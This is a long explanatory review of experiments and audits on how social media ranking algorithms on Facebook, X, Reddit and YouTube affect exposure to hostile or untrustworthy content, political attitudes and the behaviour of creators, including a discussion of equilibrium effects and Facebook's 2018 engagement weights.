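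The ranked feed in the comparison differed from Facebook's usual one because Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election. Meta wanted to slow the spread of viral posts and tighten the moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effect of these changes in a separate dataset from Meta. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from election day until early March 2021 than in the months before and after.

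Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. The emergency changes could explain part of that gap. If they cut the ranked feed's share by 24% during the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 32%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. A surge in false claims about the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

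*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of the collaboration, objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes. Guess and colleagues did warn that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta has never published the timing and effects of most of the changes.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also matters for political attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one, so it can't show whether Facebook's everyday ranking affects those attitudes. But Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and their analysis gives no evidence that everyday ranking affects them.

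A later result from the same project suggests that the amount of untrustworthy content may not have made much difference to attitudes anyway. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 16,000 users. For three months, Meta removed posts from half of these users' feeds if they came from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but there was no measurable change in any of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform, which included belief in false claims, polarization and trust in the media. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, reviews the results in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

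Rizoiu points out that the experiment removed few posts. The average Facebook user in it lost about three out of 250 a day. Exposure was also uneven, with 23% of US accounts receiving nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content. The heaviest consumers of that content showed no change either, but the estimates for them are less precise. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so the experiment left undetected misinformation in users' feeds.

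### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had already used a ranked feed, possibly for years. If a feed has lasting effects, removing it may reveal little about what it did when people first started using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, without X's participation, they randomly assigned active US users to either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one.

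The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | People | Turning it off | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 1,206 | −1.6 | 3,759 |
| Share of own policy priorities that Republicans also stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 1,206 | +0.9 | 3,759 |
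| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 1,206 | −1.0 | 3,759 |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 1,158 | −0.8 | 3,542 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 556 | +0.2 | 1,831 |

None of the effects of turning the algorithm off was statistically significant. The intervals for turning it on are wide, and several come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. An index that combines all the questions about policy and current events gives stronger evidence. Turning the algorithm on moved the index to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), while turning it off hardly moved it.

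The comparison that showed no effect included three times as many people as the one that showed an effect, so a lack of data does not explain this asymmetry. If turning the algorithm off had an effect equal and opposite to turning it on, it would have moved the index about 0.12 to the left. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, chance alone would seldom produce an asymmetry this large.

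Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, while Democrats' views barely moved, though the sample is too small to be sure of this difference. Turning on the algorithm changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by only −0.004 standard deviations. Some of people's opinions became more conservative, but they didn't change party or feel noticeably different about the two sides. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks.

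### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow the accounts they discover through the algorithm. X's ranked feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news outlets. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see those activists, because it contains posts from every account they follow.

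To test this, the researchers compared what participants would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. For people who had switched to the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than for those who had stayed on the chronological one, an increase of 60%. Turning the algorithm off produced no such change. In Dean and colleagues' framework, the accounts a user follows are part of the user's internal state, which the algorithm alters and which doesn't reset when the algorithm is switched off.

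The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and only 599 participants in total supplied a copy of their feed at the end. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of following new accounts from the effect of seeing different posts for seven weeks. A study that turned the algorithm on but prevented some users from following new accounts could separate the two.

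Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed. People had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological one were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much people like to control what they see. Since the ranked feed is the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. The study therefore doesn't show how the algorithm affects people who are new to X, as Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

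If lasting follows are the explanation, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing its feed, because people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this prediction. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

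The mechanism could also explain why the X and Meta experiments found different results, since the Meta experiments only turned the algorithm off. Nobody has tested whether turning it on for people who use a chronological Facebook feed would change their opinions. The direction of any effect could also differ on other platforms, because it depends on which posts a platform's algorithm promotes.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

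Researchers usually need a platform's help to experiment on its features, and platforms rarely give it (CSMaP, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by using a setting that X offered to everyone, but this limited them to the two feeds X had designed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested their own feeds with a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed and reordered it before it appeared on the screen (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

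A language model scored political posts on eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of participants' feeds before the experiment.

The trial ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

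Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 points (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States. In short surveys within the feed, the effects were similar in size, and participants also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. The effect on emotions had faded by the final survey.

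Both intervals nearly include zero, so either result would be weak evidence on its own. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which strengthens the evidence. Most participants also noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended, and the researchers excluded people who saw little political content, about a quarter of those they screened.

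### Why the two kinds of result are compatible

Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarization in a week, while three months of a chronological feed did not change it measurably. But the two experiments altered the feed in different ways. Switching to a chronological feed changes nearly everything a person sees, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. As an invented example, suppose a ranked feed shows someone 20 hostile posts a day, 12 from strangers and eight from accounts they follow. A chronological feed would remove the 12 but might add ten from followed accounts that the algorithm had ranked too low to be seen, leaving 18. Piccardi and colleagues' extension would have pushed nearly all 20 out of sight.

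Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a similar distinction in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. He thinks changing which side's posts people see often has little effect, but changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Piccardi and colleagues show that a feed can affect feelings toward the other party, but not that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues compared those two feeds directly and found no difference. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that engagement ranking amplifies hostile posts, because political posts in general attract more engagement than nonpolitical ones, although hostile political posts did not attract more than other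 political posts.

### Five rankers over six months

A larger trial has since tested whether such effects last and whether they occur on other platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned each person at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

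- one moved posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning up the feed;
- another did the same and also moved insults, moral outrage and similar content down;
- a third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value;
- the last added stories from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics.

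Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average across the five rankers. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward the other party and partly because they felt cooler toward their own. Piccardi and colleagues found a larger effect, since their two-degree change was in warmth toward the other party alone. The second and fifth rankers had the largest effects, 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, and were the only ones with individually statistically significant results.

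The evidence for the overall effect is moderate. The effect is significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive at that level. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarization for all five rankers, which is some reassurance, but they were all compared with the same control group, so the five results are not independent. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups.

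Averaged across the five rankers, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the team doesn't know why X was different. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not measurably change. A platform that adopted these rankers might therefore slightly reduce hostility between the parties but make its feed less pleasant to use.

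### What a small trial leaves unchanged

Like ordinary A/B tests, all these experiments miss equilibrium effects. Meta removed untrustworthy sources from the feeds of fewer than one in 25,000 US Facebook accounts, too few for any creator to notice the loss of audience. Participants' friends also kept their old feeds and went on sharing the same kinds of posts.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Some creators care only about views, and they get 120 from a hostile post but 100 from a calm one. They therefore post hostile content, which makes up 10% of everyone's feed. A new ranking rule then halves the chance that a user sees a hostile post.

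| Users with the new rule | Views of a hostile post | What these creators post | Hostile share of feeds with the new rule | Hostile share of feeds with the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 119.4 | Hostile | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 90 | Calm | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 60 | Calm | 0% | – |

A trial with 1% of users would show the rule halving exposure to hostile posts, although adopting it for everyone would eliminate them. A trial with half of all users would show no difference between the groups, even though the rule's effect is then at its largest. Once the rule covers more than a third of users, calm posts get more views and creators switch to them, so people with the old rule see the same calm posts as everyone else.

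To put this more generally, let *Y*(*z*, *p*) be the average outcome for users with rule *z* (1 for new, 0 for old) when a share *p* of all users has the new rule. The effect of adopting the rule everywhere is

*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = [*Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)] + [*Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0)]

A small trial, in which *p* is close to zero, estimates the first bracket but gives no information about the second, which is the equilibrium effect. In the example, each bracket is a fall of five percentage points.

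The second bracket could also have the opposite sign. If creators learned to write posts that a classifier scored as calm but readers still found hostile, the rule would do less good across a whole platform than in a trial. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would have a reason to post more constructively and users, once less polarized, would share less polarizing material. That is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. They also write that they probably measured equilibrium effects, since users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, but they mean only each user's own adjustment while creators and other users stayed the same.

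Milli and colleagues make a similar point about the Meta feed experiment, which could not detect whether ranking affects attitudes by changing what people post. Experiments can also miss effects that ranking had on posts before they began. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a blog post by a former employee of a social media company, describes an internal experiment that turned ranking off for a small group of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, and the company's report concluded that ranking was good for people. The former employee objects that ranking had encouraged creators to post large amounts of mediocre content, because the algorithm would hide the worst of it. Without ranking, users saw all of it, but much of it might never have been posted if the platform had always been chronological.

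### Experiments that could reach creators

To measure equilibrium effects, an experiment has to change the feeds of enough people for creators to notice. One way is to divide a social network into communities whose members mostly follow one another, then apply the new rule to everyone in some communities and nobody in others. This works best on a service such as Nextdoor, where posts stay within a neighbourhood. It works less well on X, where many creators have followers across many communities. In the example above, a creator with only 30% of their audience in communities with the new rule would have no reason to change.

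Randomizing communities also requires far more participants, because people in the same community tend to be alike. The effective sample size is roughly

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of people, *m* the number in each community and *ρ* how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With 100,000 people in 100 communities of 1,000 and a correlation of just 0.02, the experiment is only as informative as one with about 4,800 separate individuals. That is about half the number in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose effect on polarization was barely detectable.

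A platform could instead randomize whole regions or countries. Many creators have a mainly local audience, especially where a language is spoken in only one country, so the new ranking would apply to most of their audience. But there are few countries to compare, and an election or a scandal in one of them could easily have a larger effect than the ranking. Researchers would need to track each region for a long time before and after the change. Policy changes sometimes resemble this design by accident. In April 2025, for example, Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme throughout the United States, which affected readers and creators together. But Meta did not choose the country at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effects of other events there.

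Randomizing creators would show more directly whether they adapt. The platform could score some creators' posts by the new rule for all viewers, tell those creators about it, and compare what they post over the following months with what others post. The main difficulty is that creators compete for the same attention. Suppose 100 creators each get 100 views, and a new rule gives half of them 110. If total attention is fixed, the others fall to 90, and the experiment shows a gap of 20 views. If the rule applied to everyone, each creator would get 100 views again. The experiment could therefore show how creators respond to a change in their relative rewards, but not how they would behave in the long run if the rule applied to everyone.

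A more informative design would vary the share of users who get the new rule across communities, for example 1% in some, 50% in others and everyone in the rest. Researchers could then compare users in different communities who still had the old rule. In the example, hostile posts would make up 10% of these users' feeds in the 1% communities and none in the 50% communities. Because these users all have the same ranking rule, the difference must come from what others do. The communities would still need to be fairly separate, and the experiment would need to run long enough for creators to discover what the new rule rewards.

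Browser extensions are poorly suited to experiments on whole communities, because few people in a community will install one. Platforms can reach everyone in a community, but their experiments would include people who had never agreed to take part. Services that let users choose their own algorithm may avoid both problems. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. If much of a community adopted such a feed, creators there would have a reason to adapt to it. Users would choose the feed themselves, so researchers would have to randomize something else, such as which communities they invite first.

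## Audits of what feeds amplify

An audit records what a feed shows without changing it, whereas the field experiments above changed people's feeds and measured the effects. Researchers say a feed amplifies a kind of post if it shows more of that kind than some alternative would, so an audit's result depends on the alternative they choose.

### Three audit designs

One audit design compares a user's ranked feed with the same user's chronological feed. A volunteer installs a browser extension that copies the top posts from the ranked feed, and the researchers also collect the newest posts from the accounts the volunteer follows. This separates the effect of ranking from the volunteer's choice of accounts. But a chronological feed is biased towards frequent posters, since an account that posts 20 times a day takes up 20 times as much space as one that posts once. The design also works poorly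 for TikTok, because its main feed depends little on whom people follow.

Automated accounts, or bots, give researchers more control than real users' accounts do, because two bots can have histories that differ by only one action. A bot watches a fixed series of videos, then follows a simple rule, such as always playing the next recommendation, and records what the platform offers. People don't follow such rules, so the bot's recommendations may differ from what real users see.

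Donated browsing data record the pages that volunteers visit, often over many months. The data can show whether someone reached a video from a recommendation, a subscription or a link on another site, but they usually leave out the recommendations that people ignored.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier bot and browsing studies, whose results differ on the algorithm's role. Bots that blindly followed recommendations received politically biased ones, which suggests that the algorithm is partly to blame. But in browsing data, people's viewing of radical videos did not on average increase over time or during long sessions, and it closely matched what they viewed elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they were already looking for such material.

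### Angry tweets that users did not want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US Twitter users. Their browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each ranked feed, covering the screen so that participants would not see them early. Participants then rated these tweets and the ten newest from accounts they followed, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

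Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the author's political opponents. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed a similar pattern, so the result does not depend only on how participants perceived the authors' anger.

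Participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, engagement and stated preference conflict. The gap in preference is modest, though, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

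### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also tests an alternative feed. The researchers scored roughly twenty tweets for each participant, giving a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

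The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made people feel about each side. A platform that gave people what they asked for could therefore make its feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

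The researchers removed much of this problem with a small change to how they broke ties. When two tweets had the same score, they chose the one without hostility toward a political out-group. The resulting feed had far less hostility than either of the original ones, and it did not show people more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible scores, so the tie-breaking rule has a large effect on the feed.

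These results come from choosing ten tweets out of about twenty, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Ranking by stated preference may also affect other kinds of division differently. Milli and colleagues contrast their results with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where it reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group.

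### Posts that clash with users' values

People can want to see a post without agreeing with the values it expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured values directly in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values that psychologists have tested across cultures, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension collected each person's ranked and chronological feeds, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values in each post.

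Among posts from accounts that study participants followed, X tended to promote to the ranked feed those about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which those values appeared in the person's feeds or actions. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, with no difference between the parties. For the values that X amplified, the correlation was −0.15 (−0.17 to −0.13).

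| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The result for Democrats is more reliable. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats but changed sign to 0.04 for Republicans, so X's ranking may not conflict with Republicans' values at all. Even −0.23 is a weak correlation. A Democrat's feed still contains many posts that express their values, but ranking makes those posts less prominent than the person's choice of accounts alone would.

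### Whether replies are to blame

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X learns too much from replies. People like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to object. X's model then predicts that they will reply to similar posts, which raises those posts' scores and gives people more to object to. Likes and reposts, which make up most engagement, matched people's values fairly well. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with, but this is true only of some replies.

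Replies were 6.8% of engagement, so they could have this effect only if X gave them a large weight. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times the 0.5 given to a like. If people responded as X predicted, and every response other than a reply was a like, replies would contribute about two thirds of the total points (0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92, compared with 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47 for likes). The weights may have been different by late 2024, since Twitter had already updated its published table once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described it.

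The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 usable engagements from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies rest on about 65, divided between two parties. In an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished, three members of the team call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun". In their paper, the researchers are more cautious and leave the explanation for future experiments to test.

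The partisan gap could also arise if X promoted posts about rules and tradition to everyone because they were popular across the platform. Those posts would clash more with Democrats' values if Democrats care less about rules and tradition, regardless of what anyone replied to. The study's data give this some support, since the posts that attracted the most engagement from X users in general matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Epstein told 404 Media that the gap could come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from Democrats being more inclined to engage with posts they dislike (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). An experiment that varied the reply weight for randomly chosen users could separate these explanations.

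A reply can also be a good sign. Li and Gao classify replies as thoughtful engagement because writing one takes more effort than clicking. They found that among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility ones. Both studies could be right, because an accurate news story can still offend a reader's values. But a platform that gave replies less weight to reduce arguments might favour less credible sources. In Li and Gao's simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it.

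### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", because angry replies led people to see more of the same. He said that a month earlier X had multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a related change in mid-July that made people's replies more prominent under their friends' posts.

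X's public code supports part of this account. By August, the general reply weight had fallen well below its 2023 level. According to Mick's reading in December, a predicted reply between two people who follow each other was worth 20 points and a like 0.708, a ratio of about 28, which is close to the old ratio for all replies. The code cannot confirm that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Researchers would have to repeat the audit on the current feed to check that, because Epstein and colleagues' data come from almost two years before the change.

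Besides changing the reply weight, platforms could let people rank posts by the values those posts express. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have built controls that do this, though Epstein acknowledges that such feeds could become echo chambers.

### When the algorithm is more moderate than the user

Studies of YouTube and Google search provide the main evidence against blaming algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues note that these studies have found little sign of filter bubbles. Hosseinmardi and colleagues test this most directly for YouTube by comparing what people chose with what the recommender would have given them.

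They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From these they selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the other 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, by playing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

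user's contribution = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The average result was positive under all three rules. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. Recommendations also did not become more extreme as the bots kept following them.

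In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the history was. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history, so someone who wants to leave a partisan niche can do so but will keep seeing partisan recommendations there for a while.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender, on its own, would have pulled these viewers further to the right. It does not cover left-wing partisans, whom the first experiment left out, or YouTube before 2019, when the company made major changes to its algorithm. The result for the heaviest viewers may also be too favourable to YouTube. The researchers identified those viewers from all 120 videos, including the 60 they later used to measure user choice. Some people probably qualified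 because they happened to watch unusually partisan videos among those 60, which could not have affected the recommendations the bots followed.

A bot that picks at random is also a poor stand-in for someone with strong tastes. Suppose three of 30 sidebar videos are far-right. The bot picks one of them 10% of the time, but a committed viewer may pick one every time. The formula attributes nearly all of that difference to the user, even though the recommender supplied every video. Past recommendations may also have partly shaped the person's earlier history, and the formula counts that influence as the user's preference too.

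### Two meanings of user choice

The audits of Twitter and X seem to contradict the YouTube study because they use different comparisons. Suppose that 10% of the posts from accounts someone follows are hostile, that the ranked feed raises this to 15%, and that 30% of the posts the person clicks on are hostile. The algorithm amplifies hostility compared with a chronological feed, but moderates it compared with the person's clicks. If the person says they would like only 5% of their feed to be hostile, the algorithm is showing them three times as much hostility as they say they want.

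Much of the dispute over user choice and algorithms is therefore about which choices to count. Clicks show what people do when a video is in front of them, but the impulsive users in the models described earlier may regret what they click. Following an account is more deliberate, but it covers everything the account posts. Survey answers are the most reflective, but they have no consequences for the person answering, and people may describe better taste than they have. Hosseinmardi and colleagues show that partisan viewers choose partisan videos, but they did not ask whether those viewers were glad to have watched them.

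A record of what people saw doesn't show whether it changed their beliefs. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may fade within minutes. Meta's experiment with untrustworthy sources suggests that seeing more of something can have little effect on opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm shifted some opinions. Finding out whether a change in what people see affects their opinions requires an experiment that follows them over time.

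Like the field experiments, a comparison of ranked and chronological feeds misses equilibrium effects, so it can understate the effect of ranking. Suppose that 10% of posts were angry before a platform introduced ranking, and that creators then learned that anger brings exposure and raised the share to 20%. If the ranked feed now shows 30% angry posts and the chronological feed 20%, an audit will measure an increase of 10 percentage points, although the share users see has risen by 20 points since ranking began. The audit would give the same result if creators had not adapted and 20% of posts had always been angry.

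## How creators respond when ranking changes

To find out whether creators adapt, researchers need records of what people posted before and after a ranking rule changed. The best-documented change is Facebook's early 2018 change to its News Feed, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, later disclosed internal documents containing the new weights, warnings from staff, and complaints from publishers and political parties. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook did and what people told it, but weaker evidence that creators changed what they made.

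### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. That November, the company decided to optimise the feed for "meaningful social interactions", and staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result.

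| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols, whatever it said. A short insult from a stranger was therefore worth nine points, the same as a friendly comment of the same length.

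Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice that would reduce time on Facebook but make it better for people. Adam Mosseri, the head of the News Feed, warned publishers that their reach might fall (Nieman Lab, 2018). In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a less public motive in the documents, the fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The change worked by that standard, since in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

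### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive content. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while videos about news and articles about animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

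Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher who checked 13 publishers found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers among them got more clicks when they had more negative comments. This is a correlation, and the stories that annoy people may also be the ones they most want to read, but it suggests that other publishers had the same temptation.

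In April 2019, Facebook staff who had visited Europe wrote up similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". According to Hagey and Horwitz, some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

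These are the most direct statements that a ranking rule changed what creators made. But they are estimates by people who had a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and Facebook's researchers did not name the Polish party.

### What the parties posted

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, checked the story against the parties' public posts for a Washington Post article, which Stars and Stripes (2021) also ran. He found that negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. The rewards therefore seem to have changed as the parties said. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018.

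Neither record fits the account of a sudden turn to attacks. The unnamed party could have been a smaller one, or the attacks could have appeared on unofficial pages. Batorski says much of the parties' online war takes place on such pages, but he did not analyse them, and a study of official posts would miss attacks that moved there.

A wider study also suggests that a negative share of 80% would have been exceptional. Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, coded 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. The parties wrote fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones, but users shared the negative ones more. The study covers only one election, so it can't show whether the negative share had risen since 2017.

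In Spain, the share of political discussion on public Facebook pages made up of insults and threats grew by 43% over 15 months, according to research by the risk consultancy Constella Intelligence that Hagey and Horwitz cite. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the ranking changed, so the algorithm's effect can't be separated from that of the national crisis using this figure.

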